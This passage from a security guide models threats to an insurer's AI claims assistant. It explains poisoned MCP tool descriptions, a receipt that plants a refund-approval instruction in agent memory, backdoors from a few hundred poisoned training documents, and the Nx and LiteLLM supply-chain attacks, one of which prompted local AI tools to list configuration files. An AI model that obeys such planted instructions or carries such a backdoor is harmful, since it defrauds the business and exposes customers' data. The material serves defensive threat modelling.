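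When an agent runs under a shared service account, every request has the same reach, whoever prompted it. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase guide to finding threats in agent systems, describes the confused deputy as a trust boundary problem because an agent with a service account may cross boundaries that its user could not. The logs record the account but may not show which customer or email led to an action or, if several agents share the account, which agent acted. The Five Eyes agencies warn about keys that never change or that several agents share, because whoever steals one can act as any of those agents.

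If the agent acts under the user's identity instead, a customer in the chat can reach only their own record, even if they fool the assistant completely. This greatly limits direct prompt injection. It does less against indirect injection, where the user is often the victim. In EchoLeak, Copilot had the employee's access, so an outsider could still reach the employee's files by sending an email. Acting as the user also makes accountability harder. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a computer-use agent inherits all the privileges of the user's session, and no one can later tell from the logs whether the agent or the user took an action.

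The better arrangement combines both identities and adds a limit for the task:

allowed = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. In the chat, the assistant's account may read all records, the customer may read one and the claim needs one, so the assistant may read only one. For Copilot, the third set would have mattered most, because the employee's rights were broad. The system must define what the task needs before the model reads any untrusted text. If the model determines this itself, an attacker can manipulate it into adding more to the set.

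Inbound email is harder because nobody has logged in, so the second set is empty. The sender's address can't fill it because anyone can forge one. The insurer could ask the sender to log in before the assistant opens a record, or limit the assistant to the claim whose reference number the email quotes. With that limit, an outsider who found a customer's reference number could reach that customer's record instead of every customer's.

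The permissions table needs an identity field with four possible values: the user's own, a shared account, the agent's own, and the agent's own used on behalf of a named user. It should also show when the system checks each permission. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a customer-support agent checks its permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling component can call account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

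### The five risk categories

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories, and the procurement case belongs to the first. They illustrate each category with an invented scenario, so the table below shows what could happen rather than how often it does. The right-hand column applies each category to the insurer.

| Category | The agencies' scenario | What the insurer should check |
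|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's excessive access | Why svc-claims can read all records |
| Design and configuration | An agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up | Whether each lookup triggers a new check |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to | What the assistant could do if a request adds a second task |
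| Structural | Agents pass on errors, pick a malicious tool and spread its instructions | Which components accept the assistant's output unchecked |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which caused the mistake | Whether the log links each payment request to the email behind it |

The categories overlap. The purchasing agent would fit three of the five, because it has too much access, other agents trust it without checking, and its logs don't show the attack. The categories work better as questions to ask about each system than as labels for sorting attack paths.

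The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The claims assistant doesn't fit this advice because it reads customer records and requests payments. The insurer can narrow the assistant's permissions or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, the register should record who decided and why.

### MCP's host, client and server

MCP connects an agent to its tools through a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, in this case the claims assistant (COMP-1). Each client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host that uses three servers has three clients.

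This route crosses three boundaries. The first is where the client turns the model's output into a request, which is the last point at which the insurer's own code can check the arguments. The second is between the client and the server, where attachments leave the insurer and text comes back. A login here confirms which server is answering, but doesn't make its text trustworthy. The third is between the server and any further services it calls with its own credentials. The insurer may not know about these services, so it should ask the conversion company whether it passes documents on.

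The second boundary almost disappears when a server runs on the host machine. Unless the team isolates the server, it runs as an ordinary program and may be able to read the machine's files and credentials, including those of svc-claims (A3). The package that contains the server could also be malicious, so moving a supplier's server in-house replaces one risk with another. The register should record where each server runs and under which account.

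None of these boundaries keeps the servers' text separate inside the context. If the insurer added a weather server to check for hail on a given day, its text would sit next to the description of the mail tool and could contain instructions meant to change how the assistant uses that tool. Chu cites a study in which a malicious tool interfered with other tools through the shared context, and reports that 75 per cent of the tools in toolchains built with two popular programming frameworks proved vulnerable. Each new server is therefore an entry point to everything the assistant can do, however limited the server's own tools are.

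The host usually loads a server's tool descriptions when it connects, so an instruction hidden in one can be in the context before the user's first message, and the model may follow it without ever calling that tool. MCPTox, a benchmark that Shahriar and colleagues describe, put such instructions into the tool descriptions of 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded in up to 72.8 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, did so less than 3 per cent of the time. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The register should record tool descriptions and tool results separately, because the daily comparison of the server's tool list detects changed descriptions but not poisoned results.

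### Messages from other agents

The claims assistant works alone, but suppose the insurer adds a second agent that checks claims for fraud and sends its verdict to the assistant. That verdict becomes a new entry point. The fraud agent reads the same repair bills, so a customer could try to influence the assistant through the fraud agent.

An attacker can also tamper with messages between agents. In one experiment that Shahriar and colleagues cite, an agent that intercepted and rewrote messages succeeded in more than 70 per cent of attempts in most of the setups tested. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents prove their identity to each other on every connection. This protects against forged messages, but it doesn't help if the fraud agent has followed an instruction in a bill, because its harmful message is genuine. Chu makes the same point about digital signatures.

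Many systems have a coordinating agent that rewrites a user's request as a goal for another agent and puts it in that agent's system prompt. As Shahriar and colleagues explain, the user's words then carry the authority of the developer's instructions. The second agent can't see where they came from, so the register should trace a message back to whoever could have written its content and list them under "open to" along with the sending agent. A fixed message format also limits what an attacker can send. If the fraud agent may send only a claim number and a score from 0 to 100, an attacker could still pass on a false score but not an instruction.

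### Memory as a delayed entry point

Most of the attacks so far take effect during the task in which the text arrives, but an agent with memory may save the text and act on it weeks later. Chu describes an imaginary help-desk agent that receives a complaint about a missing refund, with a receipt attached. The receipt contains an instruction in tiny print to remember to approve a certain user's refunds above $500 without checking. The agent answers normally and saves the instruction in its summary of the case. Six weeks later, it finds the instruction while handling another request and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show a routine complaint and a routine refund, so only someone who compared the two sessions could see the attack.

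An attacker can plant malicious records in an agent's memory without write access to it. Shahriar and colleagues report an experiment, MINJA, in which attackers only sent ordinary queries to an agent whose memory served several users. The agent stored malicious records in 98.2 per cent of attempts, and those records later misled it in 76.8 per cent on average. The difference matters when a team reads test results, because a stored instruction does no harm until the agent acts on it.

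Following work by other researchers, Chu divides the handling of memory into writing, reading, consolidating and sharing. The insurer should ask about each stage, including who can cause the assistant to write a note and what makes it read that note again. Consolidation condenses many notes into a summary, which can turn "the customer says the bill was checked" into "the bill was checked" and lose the source. Sharing determines how far the damage spreads. A false note affects one customer's claims if the assistant keeps each customer's notes apart, but if it also keeps general lessons about handling claims, a single email might affect every customer's claims.

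The earlier rows described in free text how long an entry point's influence lasts. A field called "persistence" with fixed values makes the rows searchable. Chu's survey divides attacks into four classes by the time between planting and harm, and the field can follow them:

- **One answer:** the harm comes in the same model call.
- **One session:** the text stays in the context and takes effect before the session ends.
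- **Later sessions:** the system stores the text and reads it again.
- **Built in:** the fault is in the model or its training data and may wait for a trigger.

The team should record the longest value that applies. Chu numbers the classes T1 to T4, but the register already uses those labels for threat actors, so describing the classes in words would avoid confusion. The fourth class also includes slow drift, in which an agent's behaviour changes as it accumulates one-sided experience. No single message causes drift, so no entry-point row can capture it. To detect drift, the insurer would have to compare the assistant's decisions over several months.

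To test the notes, someone can email a harmless marked sentence and look for it in later sessions. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting and exploitation. If the sentence reappears, the team should also check whether it can find and delete every copy, including those in summaries.

### What two layered models add

Chu built the four time classes into the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), published in 2026. LASM divides an agent system into seven layers, and Chu sorted 116 research papers from 2021 to April 2026 by layer and time class. A paper can appear in several cells, so the counts add up to 144. An asterisk marks a cell for which the survey found no defence.

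| Layer | One answer | One session | Later sessions | Built in or drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation: the model's weights | 13 | 9* | 4* | 6* |
| Cognitive: reasoning and plans | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3* |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1* |
| Ecosystem: MCP servers, packages | 8 | 3 | 1* | 0* |
| Governance: logs and oversight | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

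The last three layers have only nine entries in the two slower classes, or 6.3 per cent of the total. Chu says this neglected area contains the most severe threats, such as agents that secretly cooperate, but supports the claim with examples rather than measured losses. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant. If the insurer buys a product marketed as protecting an agent's memory, it should therefore ask how the vendor tested it.

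The table's counts are approximate. Chu sorted the papers alone, and nobody tested whether a second person would sort them the same way. Chu does not claim that any count is accurate to better than one paper either way, so a cell with one paper could really be empty. The survey also largely excludes conference talks and companies' security notices, so an "undefended" cell may have defences that nobody has published as research. Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven undefended cells, but six contain papers, and the text describes attacks on model weights that belong in one of the other three cells with papers. However, Chu admitted 26 recent papers under looser rules because they covered thinly studied areas. Those areas still have few papers, so the broad pattern is more believable than any single count.

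LASM includes a proof that a defence which reads only one layer's data can't detect an attack whose payload exists only in another. The result follows almost directly from how Chu defines the layers, but it is a useful reminder that a filter on incoming email, for example, can't detect a false note that came from the chat.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* also uses seven layers, but divides the system differently: foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and agent ecosystem. It groups memory with other data, whereas LASM gives memory its own layer. MAESTRO has separate layers for infrastructure and access control, which makes it harder to forget the host's credentials (A3) or svc-claims. The conversion server is in LASM's sixth layer, but in MAESTRO it could be in the third, which includes MCP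 servers, or the seventh, which includes outside services. "Layer 3" alone would be ambiguous in the register, so the team should write the model's name next to the number. LASM is more helpful for asking when an attack takes effect, and MAESTRO for checking that no component is missing.

### Why counts of papers don't measure risk

Of the 86 papers on threats to agents that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 74 described an attack through a specific entry point. About 57 per cent of these used the user's message or the system prompt. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, observations of the agent's surroundings (such as web pages and screenshots) in 20, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in 5. No paper described an attack through an agent's reflections on its own output. Some papers covered several entry points, so the counts overlap.

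These numbers are an unreliable way to rank entry points because they partly measure what is easy to study. Shahriar and colleagues note that testing a chat message requires no tools, memory or second agent. An experiment on memory needs several sessions, and popular benchmarks clear the context between tasks, so researchers who wanted to attack memory had to build their own tests. The counts also depend on the categories. Chu assigns 15 entries to coordination between agents, three times as many as Shahriar and colleagues find for messages between agents. This is partly because Chu also counts papers on defences and benchmarks.

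Estimating the risk of an entry point requires knowing how many companies expose it, how often attackers try it and what they gain. Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't provide that information. The insurer has no second agent, so it faces no risk from messages between agents, however many papers cover them. Its risk from the notes could be high, even though only one of the 25 benchmark papers in the survey tests persistent memory.

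The register should record whether a test's success rate counts all attacks that diverted the agent or only those that achieved the attacker's goal. In WASP, a test of web agents, up to 85.7 per cent of attacks diverted the agent, but at most 16.7 per cent achieved the attacker's goal.

### The rows for E4 and the notes

The notes now get their own row, M1. The identifier starts with M instead of E because outside text reaches the notes only through another entry point. COMP-3 is the conversion server, and COMP-4 is the store that holds the notes.

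| Field | E4: conversion server | M1: claim notes |
|---|---|---|
| Component | COMP-3, run by a supplier | COMP-4, run by the insurer |
| Channel | Tool descriptions and tool results | Stored text |
| Open to | T4; T1 and T2 through the documents they send | T1 to T4, through E1 to E4 |
| Trust boundary | TB-4: supplier's server to COMP-1 | TB-5: the assistant's context to COMP-4 |
| Check at the crossing | None on the text | None |
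| Text reaches the context | Descriptions on connection, results after each conversion | When the assistant reads the notes again |
| Persistence | Later sessions, because the host loads the descriptions again | Later sessions, with no expiry date |
| Identity | A key issued by the supplier | svc-claims |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, for documents already sent | Only if each note names its source |
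| Still unknown | Whether the supplier keeps documents or passes them on | Whether notes name their source; whether one customer's notes can appear in another's claim |
| Owner | Claims IT team | Claims IT team |

T1 and T2 appear under E4 because the conversion server returns text they wrote, although neither can log in to it. T4 can do more with the same connection. It can change any customer's bill during conversion and add instructions to the tool descriptions, which reach the assistant even when nobody sends an attachment.

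## Entry points in the model, data and software supply chain

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sends text to a system whose parts work as intended. An attacker can also change one of the parts before the insurer installs it. The claims assistant depends on parts the insurer did not make: a language model that another company hosts, an embedding model from a public hub (E5) and many software packages.

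### From training data to the next update

Different people can change a model at each step of its life. For E5, the steps look like this:

| Step | Who can change something | What they can change | Which check could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who can publish on a site that the developer copies | Some of the training documents | Filtering, records of each document's origin |
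| Training | The developer's staff, intruders on the training machines | Data, settings, weights | Access logs, comparison with a saved copy of the data |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever adapts the model or supplies the examples | Behaviour on particular inputs | Review of the examples, tests before and after |
| Publication | Whoever controls the hub account (T5) | Every file on the model's page | A signature, if T5 doesn't hold the key |
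| Download | Whoever runs a mirror or the insurer's own file cache | The file that arrives | A hash from a separate source |
| Conversion | Whoever runs the conversion program | File format, numerical precision, weights | The same test inputs on both versions |
| Loading | Anyone who can edit the host's files or settings | Which file loads and which code runs with it | A hash check just before loading |
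| Update | T5, if the insurer fetches new versions automatically | All of the above | A fixed version, tests before each change |

These people have different degrees of control. A stranger who publishes a few training documents can only contribute to the dataset, much as the sender of an email contributes to the context. As Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note, even an attacker with full control of the training data can only influence the model. T5 has more power, since whoever controls the hub account can replace the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with any others.

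Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also point out that training only needs to read the dataset, and that a deployed system reads its model without writing to it. The account that runs E5 should therefore be able to read the model file but not overwrite it. Test results need protection too, because someone who can alter them could get a tampered model approved.

Updates deserve the most attention, because each one repeats the earlier steps. *SoK* lists the update channel as the place where a supply-chain compromise persists. If the claims assistant fetches the newest version of E5 whenever it restarts, T5 can choose when to attack, and the insurer's tests of the old version no longer apply.

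### Code that runs and behaviour that changes

A malicious model file can run code on the machine that loads it, or it can contain weights that change the model's behavior. These effects need separate rows in the register because they lead to different assets and require different checks.

Many older model files use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions on the machine. Loading a malicious file can therefore start a program with the rights of the account that loads it, before the model has processed any input. At the insurer, T5 could use this to reach the credentials of svc-claims (A3). Software packages can have the same effect through install scripts, which run during installation.

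Backdoored weights make a model give wrong results for some inputs, but they contain no foreign code, and the program runs as usual. A backdoored version of E5, for example, might rank a particular wiki page first whenever a question contains a trigger word. It can't add text of its own to the context, so T5 would need a suitable page that is already in the wiki, or help from an employee who can edit one (T3).

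The repairs also differ. If a file has run code, the insurer has to replace every credential the machine could read, because deleting the file doesn't make stolen passwords safe again. If the problem was in the weights, the insurer has to install a different model, rebuild the wiki index with it and review the claims the assistant handled while the old model was in use.

The safetensors format avoids the danger of pickle by storing only arrays of numbers and a header that describes them. Loading a safetensors file runs no code from it, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor. A model's page on the hub may also offer Python code, which some loading libraries run if a setting allows it. The register should record that setting as well as the file format.

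Converting a pickle file to safetensors can trigger an attack because the program usually loads the pickle file first. The insurer should therefore convert files on an isolated machine without credentials. The converted file will not match the publisher's hash, so the team should record the hashes of both files and the program used for the conversion.

### What the checks prove

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the hash matches, the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. This doesn't help if the insurer copies both the file and the hash from a page that T5 controls, because T5 can replace both. The insurer should calculate its own hash on the day it tests the model and check the file against that hash every time the model starts.

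A signature also shows that someone who held a particular key approved the file. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of the source code and build process a file came from.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash | It was already malicious then |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed this file | An attacker stole the key, or the signer didn't know about a backdoor |
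| Provenance attestation | The file came from a certain build process | An attacker changed the source code or the build process |
| Safetensors format | The weights file runs no code when it loads | The weights contain a backdoor, or accompanying code is malicious |
| Behaviour tests | The model gave acceptable results on the test inputs | A trigger that nobody tested changes the results |

Signatures, hashes and build attestations don't detect poisoned training data that the developer accepted in good faith. The developer would sign the resulting model, the hash would match, and the attestation would correctly name the build process. A matching hash is therefore good evidence that the file wasn't swapped, but almost no evidence against a backdoor from training. The register's control rows should state which of these two threats each check covers.

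### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more data, so poisoning them would have required more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant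 to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

They measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor. They ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total, to check that the results weren't due to chance.

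A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average. For N poisoned documents and a model with P parameters, the poisoned share of the training data is therefore

share = 1,680 N / (20 P)

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

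The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, including requests that contained a similar phrase instead, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

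The experiment doesn't show that poisoned documents would lead to a working attack on a product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool in certain situations may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers apply before release. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved an embedding model like E5.

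Getting the documents into the training data may be the easier part. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would affect about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public training dataset. That 0.27 per cent is over a thousand times the share of poisoned data that worked on the largest model.

If the insurer fine-tunes a model on past claims, customers' letters become training data, and T1 and T2 can then influence the model. In the register, the team should record how many documents one outsider could contribute, as a number rather than a percentage, because a percentage would look reassuringly small in a large archive.

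### The Nx compromise

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about 6 million installs a week from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx that stole credentials from developers' machines.

On 21 August, the Nx team added an automated check that inserted the titles of proposed code changes into a command without cleaning them. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), a copy of the maintainers' full advisory, someone publicly pointed out the flaw that evening, and the team removed the check from the main branch the next day. Older branches still contained it. On 24 August, an attacker proposed a change with commands in its title, apparently to one of those branches. The commands ran with the repository's permissions, started the team's publishing process with altered code and sent its npm token to the attacker.

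Two days later, the attacker used the token to publish the malicious versions. The install script in these versions searched for text files and credentials and uploaded what it found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, by prompting them to list configuration files. An agent on a laptop can therefore help an attacker who got in some other way, which is another reason to find the claims handler's desktop agent.

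Some victims didn't use Nx in their projects. An Nx extension for a code editor installed the newest release of the package just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner reports that the malicious packages were available for four hours. The advisory shows that this was true of most of them, but npm did not remove two others until the next morning, almost twelve hours after publication. The fakes lacked a provenance attestation, which helped the team recognise them, but npm installed them anyway. A check like this needs the value "detects" in the register unless the insurer's own installer rejects packages that fail it.

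An attestation might not have revealed the attack if the attacker had published through the Nx team's own publishing process. The attacker had already made that process run altered code once, to steal the token. The team has since replaced its stored token with short-lived credentials and requires a person to approve each release.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call many language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirm the compromise.

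The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, the vulnerability scanner in LiteLLM's build process, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build process didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran a compromised release. The scanner shared an environment with the publishing step and could read the long-lived PyPI credentials stored there. The attackers could use those credentials to upload packages directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

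The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so any Python program run in an environment where the package was installed would trigger the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

The two accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI puts normal traffic at around 1,700 installs a minute, or only 68,000 in 40 minutes, so the longer period fits the download count better. An insurer checking its logs should in any case use the wider window that LiteLLM recommends, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

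A supplier's public channels may also be unreliable during an incident. FutureSearch, which says it was the first to alert PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. The register should therefore list a second way to reach each important supplier.

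Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image installed fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest. PyPI advises application developers to use lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package. A list of version numbers doesn't count as a lock file because it contains no hashes.

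PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases from the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Nx, which the registries removed within hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the insurer needs a way to make exceptions. It works only if someone else finds the problem before the cooldown ends, and a backdoor in model weights could easily go unnoticed for longer than three days.

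The insurer's list of entry points has no row for packages, so the team should add one as E6. This entry point is open to anyone who can publish a package that the assistant installs, either directly or as a dependency of another package. The build process needs its own component row because it holds credentials and runs third-party code.

### What a bill of materials adds

The insurer has to know which packages and models its systems contain to tell whether an incident like LiteLLM's affects it. An AI bill of materials can list both. The available formats differ mainly in how much they cover beyond ordinary software.

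CycloneDX treats a model as a component, alongside packages and services, and lets the author attach a model card that describes its purpose, training data and test results. SPDX 3, a standard from the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. It links models to datasets through named relationships, such as "trained on", which helps a team find every model that used a poisoned dataset.

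Chu proposes an agent bill of materials (ABOM) together with the Layered Attack Surface Model. The ABOM requires a model's name and version, the hash and origin of the system prompt, and the name and version of each connected tool. It also has fields for tool permissions, the initial state of the memory and the source of fine-tuning data. Chu finds no CycloneDX equivalent for the prompt fields, tool permissions or tool hashes, although CycloneDX allows a hash on any software component.

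The ABOM is one researcher's proposal and not yet a standard. Chu announces a schema with a validator and 12 tests in the abstract, but states in the main text that the paper presents no prototype tool. For now, CycloneDX or SPDX 3 is a safer choice for exchanging files with suppliers, and the register can hold the prompt and permission fields.

Chu argues that attacks through MCP servers can't be detected without such a list, and cites a compromised server that secretly added a blind-copy recipient to outgoing emails. The list would help if the server's code ran on the customer's machine, because the code's hash would change. A customer can't calculate the hash of code that runs on a supplier's machine, so the insurer would then have to compare the emails it asked the server to send with those that went out.

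To connect a bill of materials to the register, each component row stores the file and the identifier of the matching entry:

```json
{
  "id": "COMP-5",
  "name": "Embedding model",
  "type": "model",
  "operator": "own organisation",
  "runs_as": "svc-claims",
  "bom": {
    "file": "claims-assistant-bom.json",
    "entry": "embedding-model"
  }
}
```

When a warning about a package arrives, the team searches the bills of materials for the affected versions and follows the identifiers to the components. The team then uses the account listed in each component's row to find the account's permissions and the credentials that need replacing. The team should generate the bill of materials from the finished installation, because the developers' list may leave out packages that other packages require.

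Even a complete bill of materials for the claims assistant would have missed the routes these two attacks took. LiteLLM's build process used Trivy, and the Nx extension ran in developers' editors. Neither was part of a finished product, so build machines and developers' laptops need their own inventories.

### Models the customer can't inspect

The insurer can examine E5's file, but the language model behind the assistant runs on the provider's machines. Its weights are out of reach, and the provider may not say what it trained on. The register should still have a row for the model:

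| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact name in the provider's interface, with a date or version number |
| Weights | "Withheld" |
| Training data | "Withheld", with a link to anything the provider has published |
| Provider's statement | What it declares about security and changes, marked as "declared" |
| Assumption | For example, "The provider controls who can change the weights", with a reason and a date |
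| Tests | The insurer's own results for this version |

The version matters because a general model name can start pointing to a new model without the insurer changing anything. If the provider offers fixed versions, the insurer should use one and note when support for it ends.

Chu suggests that providers issue a certificate that ties a model's name to a particular version of their service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a key. Customers could then verify which version they were using without seeing the weights. They would still have to trust the provider, and the certificate wouldn't show that the training data was clean.

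The insurer can also run a fixed set of test claims every week and compare the answers. This may reveal an unannounced change, but it is unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set. Limits on the assistant's permissions protect the insurer whether or not the model has a backdoor.

A hosted model is safer than a downloaded one in one respect, which is that its weights file never reaches the insurer's machine and so can't run code there. But the package that connects to the provider can run code there, and it belongs under E6.

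### The row for E5

E5 keeps its identifier but gets two rows, one for each effect:

| Field | E5a: the model file runs code | E5b: the model changes search results |
|---|---|---|
| Component | COMP-5, on the insurer's host | COMP-5, used by the retriever (COMP-2) |
| Channel | Download | Download |
| Open to | T5 | T5; anyone who could add to the training data |
| Trust boundary | TB-6: public hub to the host | TB-6: public hub to the host |
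| Check at the crossing | None | None |
| Text reaches the context | No | No, but the model affects which wiki pages do |
| What the actor gains first | The rights of svc-claims, possibly its credentials (A3) | Influence over which handling rules the assistant reads |
| Persistence | Later sessions, because the code runs at every load | Built in |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only by cleaning the host and replacing its credentials | By changing the model and rebuilding the index, but not for claims already paid |
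| Still unknown | File format; whether the loader may run code from the hub; whether a restart fetches a new version | Origin of the training data; whether the publisher signs its releases |
| Owner | Claims IT team | Claims IT team |

A developer can resolve all three unknowns under E5a by checking the file and the loader's settings. If the file is a pickle, the insurer can ask the publisher for a safetensors version or convert the file in isolation. Running the model under a separate account with no permissions and no internet access would protect A3 even if a malicious file got through.

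The origin of E5's training data may stay unknown. The Claims IT team can save a few dozen typical questions with the wiki pages that should come up for each, and repeat the searches before accepting an update. It can also show the claims handler which rule the assistant applied to each payment request, so that the handler has a chance to notice a wrong page before the insurer pays.

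## Describing threat actors by the access they start with

The entry-point rows refer to T1 to T5, which the register so far describes only briefly. Many threat lists sort attackers by labels such as "criminal" or "state", but these labels don't identify an entry point. Either kind of attacker could email the claims assistant, take out a policy to use the chat, bribe a claims handler or steal the password of the hub account behind E5. The insurer would have to link a row for "criminals" to every entry point, which would make the links useless.

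Starting access is what an actor can do before the attack begins, such as sending an email or editing a wiki page. It leads directly to particular entry points, and the insurer can check much of it. For example, wiki permissions show who can use E3, but nothing shows which of those people might want to. The labels still help estimate an actor's budget and aim.

### Five classes of attacker

*SoK* sorts attackers into five classes, mainly by position:

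| Class | What the attacker can do at the start | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Use the system as any member of the public can | T1, T2 |
| Malicious content provider | Control a document, web page or outside service that the agent reads | T1, T4 |
| Supply-chain attacker | Tamper with a package, plugin or model that the system depends on | T5 |
| Insider or developer | Directly change settings, prompts or stored documents, or read secrets | T3 |
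| Compromised service | Send false data through a service that the agent trusts | T4 |

T4 appears twice because a dishonest supplier and an intruder in the supplier's network belong to different classes, but they share one row in the register.

A malicious content provider can reach the system without being a user. A garage could hide an instruction in a repair bill, and an honest customer could then upload it in the chat. The login at E1 identifies the customer but not the author of the bill. The "open to" field for E1 should therefore list T1 as well as T2, with a note that T1's text arrives in customers' documents.

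The insider class is too broad for the register. It groups T3, who can edit wiki pages, with a developer who can rewrite the system prompt or switch off logging. The insurer should add T7 for employees who administer the assistant. It should also add T6 for anyone who can publish a package that the assistant installs, because entry point E6 has no actor yet.

*SoK* also lists what each kind of attack typically requires. Poisoning an index requires the ability to change its documents, which belongs in the actor's row. Misusing a cloud service requires a token with overly broad permissions, which are part of the system and belong in the permissions table. If the team put them in the actor's row too, it would have to edit that row every time someone changed a permission.

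### What the attacker controls and knows

In NIST AI 100-2, a guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) lists four attacker "capabilities" for generative AI. NIST uses the word for what an attacker controls, not for skill:

- **Training data control:** adding or changing some of the training examples.
- **Query access:** sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs.
- **Resource control:** changing documents or web pages that the model reads while in use.
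- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters.

T3 and T4 have resource control, and T5 has model control over the embedding model. T1 has two capabilities, because an email is a document the assistant reads and T1 also receives the reply. The field should therefore accept more than one value.

The four categories don't cover everything in the register. NIST leaves ordinary attacks on software to other guides, so a model file that runs code on the host doesn't clearly fit any of the four. NIST's separate list for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, includes control of source code, which is closer to what T6 has.

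NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and uses only its normal interface. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The register's knowledge field should name the component each value applies to, because an actor may know more about one component than another. T5 may know everything about the embedding model and nothing about the wiki. T3 knows the handling rules but may not know which model applies them.

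Attackers can also gain knowledge during an attack. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60 per cent of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Attackers can also practise on openly available models, since some attacks developed on them work on closed models too. nccdavid adds that an attacker who guesses the prompt and settings can run a copy of the system and experiment without alerting the victim. An actor who starts with little knowledge therefore shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

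### The fields and the links

The earlier actor table had three fields: position, capability and aim. The fuller version has six:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Starting access | What the actor can do before the attack, with NIST's category where one fits |
| Knowledge | None, partial or full, for each relevant component |
| Skill and budget | Low, medium or high, with the date and the name of whoever judged it |
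| Aim | Theft, fraud, sabotage or use of resources |
| Observed activity | Real attack, researchers' demonstration or none found |
| Source | The report and its date, and whether it is first-hand |

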